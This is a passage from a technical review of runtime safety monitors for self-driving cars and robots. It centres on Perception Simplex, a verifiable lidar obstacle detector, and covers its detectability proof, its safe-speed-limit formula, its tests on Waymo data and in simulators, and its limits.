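The new filters reduced capability very little, adding less than a tenth of a second to flights compared with the standard barrier function and about a quarter of a second compared with no filter. Rober and colleagues also ran the learned version on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none of ten with the learned one. Ten trials with each filter are too few to establish the difference on their own, but the result agrees with the simulations.

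In all these tests, the filter had a list of every obstacle and a correct bound on the error. The vehicle's estimate of its position relative to the obstacles was wrong, but it never missed an obstacle or detected one that didn't exist.

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, examined what happens when perception error exceeds any bound estimated from familiar data. They trained a network on lidar scans of small round obstacles, then placed a simulated model car in front of much larger squares, triangles and stars. A standard filter had no collisions with round obstacles but collided in 18% of 1,000 runs with the new shapes. In a camera-based test, adding simulated fog and replacing a sphere with a cube raised the filter's collision rate from 2% to 97%.

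Their own filter widens the margin whenever a separate calculation rates the network's output as uncertain. With this filter, there were no collisions with unfamiliar obstacles in either test. But how often the model car got stuck depended heavily on how the filter measured uncertainty. It got stuck in 3.9% of the lidar runs with one method and 66.3% with another.

This is encouraging evidence for adaptive margins, but it does not supply the missing bound on distance. In the less cautious version, the car avoided collisions even though the computed error range contained the true distance only about a fifth of the time. The network was also built to report the distance and direction of exactly one obstacle, so it could misplace that obstacle but not omit it.

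### Space that the sensors do not cover

A monitor can also guard against obstacles it has not detected, if engineers know which areas the sensors don't cover and what could fit there. In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, Phan, Yang and colleagues apply this to a small robot with eight distance sensors. Each sensor covers 5 degrees, so together they cover only 40 of the 360 degrees around the robot.

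The method relies on obstacles having straight edges of a minimum length and corners no sharper than a known angle. A corner that blunt cannot reach far into the gap between two sensors without its sides crossing their beams. The monitor uses the two readings to compute a disc containing every possible position of an unseen corner. If a sensor detects nothing nearby, the monitor assumes an edge at the minimum edge length. It then checks whether any disc overlaps the area the robot could enter during the next cycle and the braking that follows. If one does, the backup controller stops the robot.

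For moving obstacles, engineers also need an upper bound on their speed to guarantee that the robot will be at rest before any collision. To guarantee that the robot leaves an approaching obstacle enough room to stop, they need bounds on the obstacle's braking and reaction time as well.

Because the discs cover more space than real obstacles occupy, the robot sometimes stops needlessly. Phan, Yang and colleagues reduced these stops by computing more precisely where the robot could go. The robot stopped beside an obstacle when its safety region was a simple circle, but drove safely past it when the region reflected the robot's actual limits on turning and acceleration.

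These assumptions suit a warehouse with shelves and pallets better than a road. In the paper's equations, the minimum edge length grows in proportion to the vehicle's stopping distance. This robot stops in 8 centimetres, so for corners of 70 degrees the minimum is about 26 centimetres. A car that needs 17 metres to stop and has the same gaps between sensors would require obstacles with edges more than 50 metres long. A car's lidar has much narrower gaps, but pedestrians and poles still have no guaranteed minimum edge length.

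The method also depends on knowing where the gaps are. A missed obstacle is usually in space that the sensor has scanned and the software has marked as empty, so the monitor does not assume that anything is there.

### Physical failures that change the vehicle

RSimplex, Wang and colleagues' version of Simplex for physical failures, addresses a different case, in which the state estimate is right but the vehicle no longer moves as the model in the safety proof predicts. For example, a damaged wheel might add friction to a cart that is balancing a pendulum.

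RSimplex adds a component that estimates the size of the discrepancy between the system's motion and the model. The backup controller takes over if this estimate exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the recoverable region. It also compensates for the discrepancy so the damaged system stays within a known distance of an ideal model. Engineers compute the recoverable region from the ideal model and leave room for that distance.

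To do this, they need to know how large the discrepancy can be, how quickly it can change with the state, and the minimum time between failures. Leaving room for damage shrinks the recoverable region, so a backup controller has to take over from the main controller earlier. Wang and colleagues recover some of that loss by preparing several backup controllers.

RSimplex explicitly assumes that no sensor or actuator fails. Its additional component would not detect a missed obstacle either, because a car approaching an undetected vehicle moves exactly as the model predicts until the impact.

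### Perception for the safety layer alone

Catching a gross miss requires a source of information that does not depend on the main perception software. Bansal and colleagues (2022) argue that the safety layer in Perception Simplex needs its own obstacle detector, because earlier Simplex designs and methods for handling uncertain position or speed do not address gross lapses in perception. If the main software misses the parked vehicle but the second detector finds it, the monitor can test the gap to that vehicle and trigger the brakes in time.

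The second detector must be verifiable, meaning that engineers can prove which obstacles it will detect and at what distance. Otherwise, they would be relying on two unproven programs to fail at different times. The car must be able to stop within the proven distance, which limits its speed. The two detectors can also fail together for reasons outside their software. If both read the same lidar, a failure of that sensor disables both.

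A full Simplex guarantee would need verified perception of everything the backup controller's safety depends on, including lanes and other vehicles' movements if the controller steers. The detector in Perception Simplex has to report only which space is occupied. This is a much smaller task, and simple geometric software that engineers can analyse can do it.

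## Guaranteeing safety against missed obstacles only

The second detector in Perception Simplex is a simple program that reads lidar data. The safety layer brakes only for obstacles that the main perception software has missed. If the main software lists an obstacle correctly but the planner chooses a bad path around it, the safety layer does not intervene, because its guarantee does not cover planning.

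### Why missed obstacles came first

Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Synergistic Redundancy*, an earlier version of the design, that nobody has yet built a backup controller that can do everything a self-driving car must do without essentially copying the main software. Such a copy would be as hard to verify as the original. Their safety layer therefore only has to be able to reach a safe state, such as standing still, not complete the trip, and engineers can add protection against one kind of fault at a time. The later Perception Simplex paper likewise describes a design that provides "guarantees against specific faults only", and engineers can extend this design by adding other verifiable capabilities.

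In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues used the four investigated fatal crashes described earlier to decide which fault to handle first. They left out other fatal crashes for lack of investigation reports, although they say those crashes seem to follow the same pattern.

Only one of the four crashes involved a prototype self-driving car, which hit the pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The cars in the other three were using driver-assistance systems, whose sensors and software differ from those of a car designed to drive itself.

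The Tempe crash is the most directly relevant to the design. The software had data on the pedestrian but lost track of her because it could not classify her consistently. A detector that only had to report solid objects in the road would not have had this problem.

### What the second detector has to report

Bansal and colleagues reduce detection to the few facts that collision avoidance requires. For each obstacle, the detector has to report the distance, with a bounded error, and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting the obstacle.

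They justify leaving out object classes with a short argument from control theory. The car has to reach its destination while staying out of the sets O₁, …, O_M, which are the areas that the obstacles occupy. Let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then, for a car at position x,

1[x ∉ O₁] × … × 1[x ∉ O_M] = 1[x ∉ O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M].

Avoiding every obstacle is the same as staying out of the combined area they occupy. The safety layer therefore must determine which space is occupied, but it does not need to separate the obstacles from one another or identify them.

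This argument takes the obstacles' future positions as given. That is harmless for a parked vehicle, but the safety layer has to predict the positions of moving obstacles. Obstacle classes help with prediction because a pedestrian and a motorcycle move differently. Bansal and colleagues agree that classes are valuable for prediction and planning manoeuvres. Without classes, a safety layer has to assume the worst about how an obstacle might move.

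An obstacle's exact height does not matter for avoiding it, as long as the detector does not wrongly place the obstacle above the car's roof. The car can pass under an overhead road sign but must avoid everything lower. The safety layer can therefore use a flat, top-down map of the scene.

The line on this map runs along the tangent to a circle centered on the car's sensor, at the point where the circle just touches the nearest part of the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues count a detection only if it covers at least 75% of the line, a minimum they chose to match a strict standard in image recognition. They tolerate this much error because the distance to the nearest point matters more, and the safety layer updates both the line and the distance with every scan.

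The safety layer applies the same criteria to the main perception software's output. If that software labels the parked vehicle a van instead of a car, this does not count as a fault. If it places the vehicle 30 metres too far away, the detection fails the distance criterion, and the safety layer treats the vehicle as missed. The guarantee therefore also covers distance overestimates that exceed the permitted error. Smaller overestimates pass the comparison, so the safety margin has to allow for them.

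### Separating obstacles from the road

For the second detector, Bansal and colleagues chose Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm by Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss. It uses geometry instead of a neural network and can process about 170,000 lidar points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer. They preferred lidar to stereo cameras because lidar's distance error grows in proportion to the distance, while a stereo camera's grows with the square of the distance.

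A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at its own fixed angle. In every direction it records a column of points, one from each laser. Depth Clustering starts with the lowest point, which it assumes to be on the road, and works upwards. For each pair of neighbouring points it computes the slope of the line between them:

α = arctan(Δz / Δx),

where Δz is their difference in height and Δx their difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road α is close to 0 degrees, and on a vertical surface it is 90 degrees. When α changes by more than a threshold from one pair to the next, the algorithm labels the upper point as an obstacle, along with every point above it in the column. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 10 degrees in their evaluation.

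Suppose the lidar is 2.2 metres above the road, and three neighbouring beams would meet an empty road at 18.8, 23.5 and 31.4 metres. A vehicle is parked 21 metres away. The first beam hits the road in front of the vehicle, the second hits the vehicle 23 centimetres above the ground, and the third hits it at 73 centimetres. The line from the first point to the second rises at only 6 degrees, so the algorithm labels the second point as road. The line from the second point to the third is vertical, a change in slope of 84 degrees, so the algorithm labels the third point as an obstacle.

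If the object were a crate 60 centimetres tall, the third beam would pass over it. The only point on the crate would be at 23 centimetres, and the algorithm would label it as road. The algorithm would not detect the crate until the car was closer and a second beam hit it, or until the slope to the single point exceeded 10 degrees.

### The detectability model

A *detectability model* is a proved statement of which obstacles a given algorithm and sensor will detect, and at what distance. Bansal and colleagues begin with a vertical obstacle on a flat road. They prove that the ground-removal test detects it in exactly two cases:

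1. At least two beams hit the obstacle.
2. One beam hits it, and the slope from the last road point to that point exceeds the threshold.

In the first case, the slope is 0 degrees between two road points and 90 degrees between two points on the obstacle. The slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, which exceeds any threshold below 45 degrees. This proof applies to every vertical obstacle that two beams hit, including a new type of trailer.

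To turn this into a rule about obstacles, engineers compute where the beams pass. A beam that points down at an angle ξ from a lidar at height H_L has a height of H_L − D tan ξ at distance D. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller than a near one to guarantee a detection. The exact minimum height rises and falls in jagged steps as successive beams reach the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues simplify it by drawing a straight line that never falls below the jagged curve. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

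y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the lidar in their driving simulator, k is 0.037 and b is −0.034 metres. An obstacle 0.75 metres tall is therefore certain to be detectable within (0.75 + 0.034) / 0.037 = 21.2 metres, and the crate within 17.1 metres. The algorithm may detect either of them earlier, but the safety argument cannot count on it.

A denser lidar improves the bound considerably. Bansal and colleagues also applied the model to the 64-beam roof lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. The exact minimum height stayed below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range.

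They extend the proof to obstacles that lean, obstacles that start above the ground, roads that change slope and lidars with small distance errors. These extensions matter because vehicles have ground clearance and roads have hills. But the height bounds they plot cover only upright, leaning and raised obstacles on level ground. For hills and noisy measurements, they derive conditions on the angles but do not convert them into a height bound. The test can never detect a surface that rises more gently than the threshold angle, because it looks the same as a sloping road.

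The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from road. Depth Clustering then groups the remaining points into objects. It draws a line between two neighbouring points and measures the angle between that line and one of the laser beams (*A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods*, 2021). If the angle is above 10 degrees, it groups the two points into the same object. A small angle means that one point lies far behind the other, so they probably belong to different objects.

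In the Perception Simplex paper, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover the detector's later steps, which are meant to reduce false alarms. Those steps might also remove a real obstacle, so until someone extends the proof to cover them, the complete detector has a weaker guarantee than its first step.

### Conditions on the air, the obstacle and the road

The detectability model holds under three conditions, which Bansal and colleagues label C1 to C3:

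- C1: every beam that meets a solid surface within range returns a measurable signal from the first surface it meets. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can break this condition, and so can surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.
- C2: the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. The gap between neighbouring columns of points grows with distance. For the Waymo lidar, whose columns are 0.136 degrees apart, it is just under 18 centimetres at 75 metres and about 5 centimetres at 21 metres. A thin sheet that lies edge-on to the beams can escape detection at any distance.
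- C3: at least one beam reaches the road in front of the obstacle, because the algorithm needs a road point to start from. The Waymo roof lidar first reaches the road 6.7 metres from the car. Closer obstacles require additional sensors mounted lower down.

Engineers can deal with C2 and C3 when they choose the sensors. C1 can fail mid-journey, so the safety layer has to check it continually. Bansal and colleagues leave the detection of fog and dust to other researchers' methods, and they exclude deliberate attacks on the lidar. A check for bad weather would not help with a very dark or mirrored object on a clear day. The journal version of Perception Simplex claims "deterministic fault tolerance", but this depends on C1, which the software can only partly check.

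### From detection to braking

The safety layer runs beside the main controller and repeats the following steps:

1. Depth Clustering extracts the obstacles from the latest lidar scan.
2. The safety layer compares them with the main software's object list. If the list does not adequately cover an obstacle, that obstacle counts as missed.
3. For each missed obstacle, the safety layer computes where the car and the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop. If the two areas overlap, the fault is safety-critical.
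4. If a fault is safety-critical, the safety layer applies the emergency brake. Otherwise it passes the information to the main software and takes no action.

The main controller only has to make its object list available. Apollo, the open-source driving software from Baidu that Bansal and colleagues used, already publishes its list. The safety layer detects obstacles directly from the lidar data, so a fault in the main perception software does not affect its detections.

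Suppose the main software misses the parked vehicle while the car is driving at 15 m/s. The car needs 15 metres to brake to a stop, plus about 15 centimetres that it travels while the software reacts. The safety layer is guaranteed to detect the vehicle from 21.2 metres. At that distance the car can still stop in time, so the safety layer reports the fault but does not brake. The main software has another 0.4 seconds, or about 6 metres, to detect the vehicle itself. If it fails, the safety layer brakes and the car stops just short of the vehicle.

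The collision test reduces needless overrides because the car does not stop for a missed obstacle that is still far away or off to one side. The faster the car is moving, the less time the safety layer can wait before braking. At the highest permitted speed, it may have to brake as soon as it detects the obstacle.

The override lasts only as long as the fault. When the main software adds the obstacle to its list, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the main controller then fails to avoid a collision.

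A safety layer that compares object lists may brake for a missed obstacle that has no effect on the planned path. For example, if the main software misses the parked vehicle but is about to turn into a side street, the safety layer may still brake. Certified Control, the design by Jackson and colleagues, checks the proposed command against sensor data and would override the main controller only if the missed vehicle made that command unsafe. Bansal and colleagues concede this advantage but reply that a check on commands can begin only after the main controller has proposed one, while their safety layer runs in parallel and can report a fault before planning has finished.

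### Deriving the safe speed limit

Detecting an obstacle at 21.2 metres helps only if the car can stop within that distance. The *safe speed limit* is the highest speed from which the car can stop in that distance.

Let D be the distance available for stopping, a the car's braking deceleration and L the longest delay between a sensor reading and the resulting brake command. A car travelling at speed v covers vL metres during the delay and v²/(2a) metres while braking. At the limit, these add up to the available distance:

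D = vL + v²/(2a).

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives the quadratic equation

v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0,

whose positive solution is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

If the delay is negligible, the speed limit simplifies to √(2aD), so doubling the detection distance D raises it by only about 41%.

Bansal and colleagues calculate the speed limit for an obstacle the height of a sedan's rear end, which they take to be 0.75 metres. The lidar has a range of 100 metres in clear air, but it is certain to detect an obstacle of this height only within 21.2 metres, so they use the shorter distance. Subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 metres leaves a D of about 21.1 metres. With a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, the formula gives a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

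Suppose the car keeps to the limit and the main perception software misses a stationary obstacle at least 0.75 metres tall. If the three conditions hold, the second detector can find the obstacle while the car still has room to stop. The comparison then reveals the fault, and the collision test triggers the brakes in time. This argument holds however badly the main software performs, as long as the object list correctly shows which obstacles that software has found.

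Some of the example's numbers are optimistic. Bansal and colleagues measured worst-case delays of 38.4 milliseconds for the second detector and 9.8 milliseconds for the fault handling that follows. The total of 48.2 milliseconds is nearly five times the 10 milliseconds used in the calculation, and would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. The 0.1-metre margin is also smaller than the distance error they allow when evaluating the detector, which is 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, or 1.16 metres at this range. Using that error as the margin would lower the limit to about 17.3 m/s.

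The formula's assumption of a stationary obstacle matters more. If another vehicle of the same detectable height were approaching at 10 m/s, the car would have to stay below about 10.3 m/s to stop before the two met. The collision test can account for such movement, but the speed limit does not.

The table shows what the formula gives when one part of the example changes.

| Situation | Detection certain within | Safe speed limit |
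|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Obstacle 1 m tall | 27.9 m | 20.4 m/s (73 km/h) |
| Obstacle 0.3 m tall | 9.0 m | 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) |
| Brakes deliver only 5 m/s² | 21.2 m | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Total delay of 0.25 s | 21.2 m | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Waymo's 64-beam lidar, obstacle 0.5 m tall | 75 m | 33.4 m/s (120 km/h) |

The minimum obstacle height is a policy choice, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that a safety standard should set it. To cover a person lying on the road, the standard would need a minimum height of perhaps 30 centimetres, which would lower the speed limit in the example by about a third. With a denser lidar, the reduction would be much smaller.

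### Haze and fog

Bad weather shortens the lidar's range, so the safety layer has to lower the speed limit. Bansal and colleagues estimate the effect with the Beer–Lambert law, under which the share of light that remains after a distance R is e^(−σR). The attenuation coefficient σ measures how strongly the air weakens the beam. The weakest signal that the lidar can register is the same in any weather, so the maximum range must satisfy

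σ_clear × R_clear = σ_now × R_now.

They use typical coefficients of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog. Haze therefore cuts the 100-metre range to 10 metres. This is less than the 21.2 metres from the detectability model, so the lidar's range now determines the limit. Subtracting the margin leaves a D of 9.9 metres, which gives a safe speed limit of about 12.1 m/s, or 44 km/h.

Fog would cut the range to 1 metre. The formula would still give a limit of 3.6 m/s, but a roof lidar with that range cannot reach the road, so C3 fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

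As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues also suggest driving at about a third of the clear-weather limit in haze and a tenth in fog. In the haze example, the exact factor of √(1/10) gives 5.6 m/s, less than half the 12.1 m/s from the full calculation. The rule is too cautious here because the obstacle's height, not the lidar's range, set the limit in clear air.

The estimate is rough, and Bansal and colleagues leave an accurate one to future work. It ignores how reflected light spreads out with distance, which limits a lidar's range even in clear air, so it probably exaggerates the effect of haze. However, wet roads can reduce braking deceleration at the same time. Droplets can also reflect the beam early and create false obstacles, which may cause needless stops but does not cause collisions with obstacles ahead.

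If slowing down can no longer restore the guarantee but the safety layer has found no missed obstacle, an emergency stop would be excessive, so the safety layer tells the main controller to find a safe place to stop, such as the side of the road. The car then depends on unverified software to pull over, just when the second detector is least able to check it.

### What the guarantee costs a car without faults

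The speed limit applies even when the main perception software is working perfectly. Suppose the main software can reliably detect vehicles 150 metres away, and its engineers let the car drive at 30 m/s on an open road. Under Perception Simplex, with the lidar from the example, the car still may not exceed 17.7 m/s.

The safety layer cannot lift the limit just because the main software seems healthy. Until its own detector finds a missed vehicle, the layer cannot distinguish the road from an empty one. At 30 m/s the car needs 60 metres to stop, so if the detector first found the vehicle at 21 metres, the car would hit it at about 24 m/s even under full braking.

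The effect of the speed cap depends on the road. Where the legal limit is 50 km/h, a cap of 64 km/h in clear weather would not slow the car, and a cap of 44 km/h in haze would slow it a little. On a motorway, either cap would make the car a hazard to the traffic behind it. Better sensors can solve much of this problem, and engineers can use the formula to calculate how much a particular lidar would raise the cap.

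The speed limit follows from the verified detector's range, not from the guarantee being partial, so a full Simplex system with the same detector would need a limit at least as strict. Perception Simplex preserves capability by letting the main controller plan its own path and choose any speed below the limit.

However, Bansal and colleagues write in their later paper on Synergistic Simplex that Perception Simplex can cause "substantial performance degradation" even when the main software has no faults. They also criticise its only override, a full stop, because it ends the trip even when the car could have steered around the obstacle. A detector that reports false obstacles degrades performance further, because the main software correctly leaves them off its list and the safety layer then treats them as missed.

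## Tests and limits of the missed-obstacle guarantee

Bansal and colleagues tested the second detector on lidar recordings from Waymo's cars and later tested the whole safety layer in simulation. None of the published tests used a physical car.

### The detector on real lidar recordings

Bansal and colleagues picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from the 202 scenes in the validation part of the Waymo Open Dataset. The selected scenes ranged from residential streets with pedestrians to highways. They used only 16 because they meant to inspect every apparent miss by hand.

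In each frame of the dataset, labelled boxes mark the true positions of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unidentified objects. Bansal and colleagues first removed obstacles closer than 6.7 metres, which the roof lidar cannot cover. They then removed those that could not have collided with the car in the time it needed to stop. About 8% of the obstacles remained.

| Stage of the test | Number of labelled obstacles |
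|---|---|
| All obstacles in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for the roof lidar | 93,030 |
| Posing a collision risk | 7,565 |
| Detected, according to the automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Candidate misses | 163 |
| Candidates explained by label errors | 153 |
| Candidates explained by split detections | 10 |

In the 153 cases of label error, the labelled box was visibly larger than the real obstacle or offset from it. One oversized label reduced the detector's coverage to 73.5%, just below the required 75%. Close to the car, where the permitted distance error is smallest, even a slightly misplaced label could make a good detection fail. The other 10 candidates showed the same vehicle in consecutive frames. The detector had split it into two boxes, and the automatic comparison ignored one because it failed the distance criterion. Bansal and colleagues counted all 163 candidates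 as detections, which left no misses.

These explanations are plausible, but the people who designed the test also judged the apparent failures. They reviewed no other cases, so they would not have noticed a label error that made a real miss look like a detection.

### How much zero misses can show

The 7,565 observations are far from independent. A vehicle that stays in view counts again in every frame, and a detector that finds it in one frame will probably find it in the next. The ten split detections of a single vehicle show how strongly the frames are related. If the observations were independent, zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. Treating each scene as one observation gives a much weaker result, because with no misses in 16 scenes, up to 17% of similar scenes could still contain one.

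The main evidence for the detector is the geometric proof, so the test is more useful as a check that real lidar data behave as the proof assumes. The check was fairly easy because nearly all vehicles and pedestrians are taller than this lidar's half-metre minimum. Bansal and colleagues call the absence of misses unsurprising. A test with tyres, planks and other low debris would have come closer to the detector's limits.

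The test also measured only misses. A detection nearer than the true obstacle counted as a success, so a detector that always reported a wall one metre ahead would have scored perfectly. The published results do not include a false-alarm count.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) reports a lower figure for a different lidar-based monitor. Its researchers added position errors to correct object lists from the nuScenes dataset and measured the share the monitor caught. For large errors, that share levelled off at about 90%, because the lidar could not see objects that were partly or fully hidden. This is compatible with the result from Bansal and colleagues, because they do not require a detector to find a fully hidden obstacle if it finds the one in front.

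### Simulated approaches to a stationary vehicle

To test the safety layer as a whole, Bansal and colleagues had Apollo drive a car towards a stationary vehicle in the LGSVL driving simulator. The car started at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, and one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs:

- The main controller drove with the safety layer switched off.
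- The car braked fully from the start, as if the main controller had crashed. This gave the best result that braking could achieve.
- The complete system drove, with an injected fault that hid the stationary vehicle from the object list sent to the safety layer.

The safe speed limit, derived earlier from the detection distance and the brakes, is 17.71 m/s. Below that limit, runs with the fault had the same outcomes as runs with immediate braking, even when Bansal and colleagues compared only the worst of the ten repetitions. Above it, runs with the fault had more collisions than runs with immediate braking.

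A safety layer can match immediate braking and still not prevent every collision. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to stop, so no safety layer could have prevented a collision in the runs that began at that speed 10 metres from the vehicle. The guarantee assumes that the obstacle is visible from at least the stopping distance.

Only three of the eight speeds, 5, 10 and 15 m/s, were below the limit. At these speeds, whenever the car could stop at all, it had at least a third of a second to spare before it had to brake. The runs therefore support the logic of the safety layer, which detected the missing vehicle and braked for it, but they do not show that 17.71 m/s is the right limit, because a limit of 16 m/s would have fitted the results equally well.

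The way Bansal and colleagues injected the fault also made the test easier. They changed only the copy of the object list that went to the safety layer, so the main controller still knew about the vehicle and could slow down for it, which it would have no reason to do in a real miss. They give this as one reason why some runs above the limit ended safely. The other two are that the lidar sometimes detected the vehicle from beyond the guaranteed distance and that false alarms sometimes made the car brake early.

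In these runs, Bansal and colleagues used the speed limit only to sort the results. The safety layer did not enforce it, so the simulation did not test the part of the design that slows the car down.

### A test with a main controller that ignores the obstacle

Bansal and colleagues fixed the problem with fault injection in their 2026 paper on Synergistic Simplex. They recorded the commands of a learned driving model on an empty road in another simulator, CARLA. They then replayed those commands with a stationary obstacle in the lane, so the main controller drove as if the road were clear.

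The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a safety layer, but stopped without a collision in all ten with Perception Simplex. This is better evidence that the safety layer can prevent a crash without help from the main controller. But the test was small, and every run used the same kind of scene, in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic.

### Reaction time

The measured worst-case delay of about 48 milliseconds lowers the speed limit to about 17.4 m/s. Bansal and colleagues assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, close to the 7.7 millisecond average they measured, but a guarantee has to use the worst case. Even 48 milliseconds is only the longest delay they observed, and a proof would need an upper bound on how long the software can take.

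These measurements also leave out the time the software spends waiting for new data. A lidar that scans ten times a second can add as much as 100 milliseconds, which would lower the limit further, to about 16.7 m/s. In the CARLA test the lidar delivered data only twice a second, so the safety layer could wait half a second for a new scan.

The limit also depends on the processor. The monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* typically takes 50 to 100 milliseconds on hardware that manufacturers could certify for safety use. All of these corrections are modest and can be included in the formula, but each one reduces the limit.

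The formula also treats the car's braking ability as fixed. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this kind of assumption in a version of Perception Simplex for autonomous aircraft that land vertically. Their system confirms in real time what the aircraft's controls can do.

### Needless braking

One simulation compared the car's speed with and without the safety layer when there was no fault. An obstacle stood in the next lane, 50 metres ahead, and the car started at 1 m/s. With the safety layer on, the car braked a little more. The only large difference came about two seconds in, when the second detector had found the obstacle but the main software had not.

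The safety layer can override the main software needlessly even when both detectors work, because the main software is slower. Its object detection took 69 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 for the second detector. If an obstacle could be in the car's way, the safety layer may brake before the main software finishes its computation.

Bansal and colleagues reply that such interruptions are brief. The safety layer repeats its decision whenever either list changes, so it releases the brakes as soon as a false obstacle disappears or the main software detects the real one. They accept some loss of comfort and speed in exchange for the guarantee. But a single drive that starts at walking pace is weak evidence that the loss is small, and in their later CARLA test only one of ten cars with Perception Simplex got past an obstacle near its lane.

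### Moving obstacles

The theorem behind the speed limit covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, obstacles moving away. Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds because it includes highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. They describe crossing traffic and other fully dynamic situations as an open problem.

Even on such a highway, a vehicle that is moving away can be dangerous. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s when another vehicle pulls in 5 metres ahead at 5 m/s. Under full braking, the car would need a gap of about 6.7 metres to slow to 5 m/s in time, so it would hit the other vehicle.

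The safety layer might avoid this collision by braking earlier. Its collision test allows for the obstacle's greatest possible acceleration, so it may react while the other vehicle is still in the next lane.

The same caution causes needless stops. At 15 m/s the car needs two seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian who can accelerate at 2 m/s² could move 4 metres. If the main software has missed a pedestrian standing 3 metres to the side of the car's path, the safety layer has to brake, even if the pedestrian never moves. Bansal and colleagues add that if the system cannot measure an obstacle's speed reliably, it must assume a high one, which makes these stops more frequent.

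### Fog, dark surfaces and attacks

Even on a clear day, a very dark vehicle could absorb the laser beams, violating condition C1, which requires every beam to return a signal. The safety layer would treat that part of the road as empty and, unlike in haze, would not slow the car.

Bansal and colleagues concede that they cannot remove this limitation while the detector uses only lidar. They propose combining several types of sensor, each with its own verifiable algorithm. A second sensor helps only if it detects surfaces that the first misses, and someone would have to prove a new detectability model for the combination. The Waymo and CARLA tests included neither fog nor dust.

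The guarantee also excludes lidar spoofing, in which an attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to create false readings. These readings could hide a real obstacle, or add a false one that causes an emergency stop if the main software did not list it too.

Bansal and colleagues do claim some protection against a different attack, which uses physical objects designed to fool a neural network. The second detector has simple physical weaknesses, such as missing objects below a minimum height, while a neural network can fail in ways that are hard to describe. They argue that an object designed to fool one would therefore probably not fool the other. This seems reasonable for an oddly shaped box on the road, but it does not cover an object made of material that lidar cannot detect.

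### Steps that the proof does not cover

The proof does not cover the detector's later steps, which group points into objects and filter out noise. The Waymo test provides some evidence about these steps because it compared the detector's final boxes with the labels. The ten split detections show that grouping can go wrong, although the detector still reported the vehicle each time. Bansal and colleagues plan to extend the proof to these steps. Omitting them would make the guarantee simpler but cause more false alarms.

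### When the main software sees the obstacle

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the guarantee's limit with an example in which a deer jumps in front of the car and the main software does not detect it. The safety layer brakes, which may prevent the collision. If not, braking still reduces the impact speed and gives the main software more time to react. Once the main software detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer.

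For a car travelling at 15 m/s with a deer 12 metres ahead, full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 6.7 m/s. If the main software detected the deer after 6 metres of braking but did nothing about it, the car would hit it at about 11.6 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that the safety layer cannot tell which path is best. Hitting a deer may be the right choice if braking or swerving would cause a worse collision with another vehicle, and only the main controller has the information to decide. However, the rule also means the safety layer would not intervene if, for example, the main software detected a fallen branch but mistook it for a harmless plastic bag.

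The rule may also fail to stop the car in time if the main software keeps losing and regaining an obstacle, as it might when its classification is unstable. The safety layer would brake whenever the obstacle dropped off the list and release the brakes whenever it returned. If the obstacle was on the list half the time and the main controller held the car's speed during those moments, a car at 15 m/s would need about 30 metres to stop instead of 15, which is more than the 21.2 metres at which detection is certain. A rule that kept braking until the main controller responded would fix this, but it would give the safety layer more authority than its designers intended.

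### Outside scrutiny

As of October 2026, no group outside the original collaboration appears to have published a replication or direct critique of Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues published the full version of the design in a peer-reviewed journal, but reviewers do not normally repeat experiments. Several of the original researchers also co-wrote the later aircraft and Synergistic Simplex papers.

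The closest outside criticism is a more general paper that predates Perception Simplex and does not evaluate it. In it, Jackson and colleagues argued that conventional runtime monitors and backup controllers are insufficient for autonomous vehicles, and they tested their own alternative in simulation and on a physical model racing car.

Bansal and colleagues have released the code for the Waymo test, so another group could independently judge the 163 candidate misses and run the detector on the 186 validation scenes that the original test left out.

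## Using the main system's outputs to avoid needless stops

Perception Simplex stops needlessly because its safety layer can only brake and has no lane information. The main software can plan a path around an obstacle and detect lane boundaries. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, lets the safety layer request a new plan from the main controller before braking and use the detected lane boundaries to determine which obstacles matter.

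### Replanning before braking

Synergistic Simplex chooses each action as follows:

1. The main controller proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it against a set of safety constraints, such as staying out of the space that a missed vehicle occupies.
2. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
3. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the violated constraints to the main controller, in a form that its planner can use, and requests a new action.
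4. If the new action passes the same check, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

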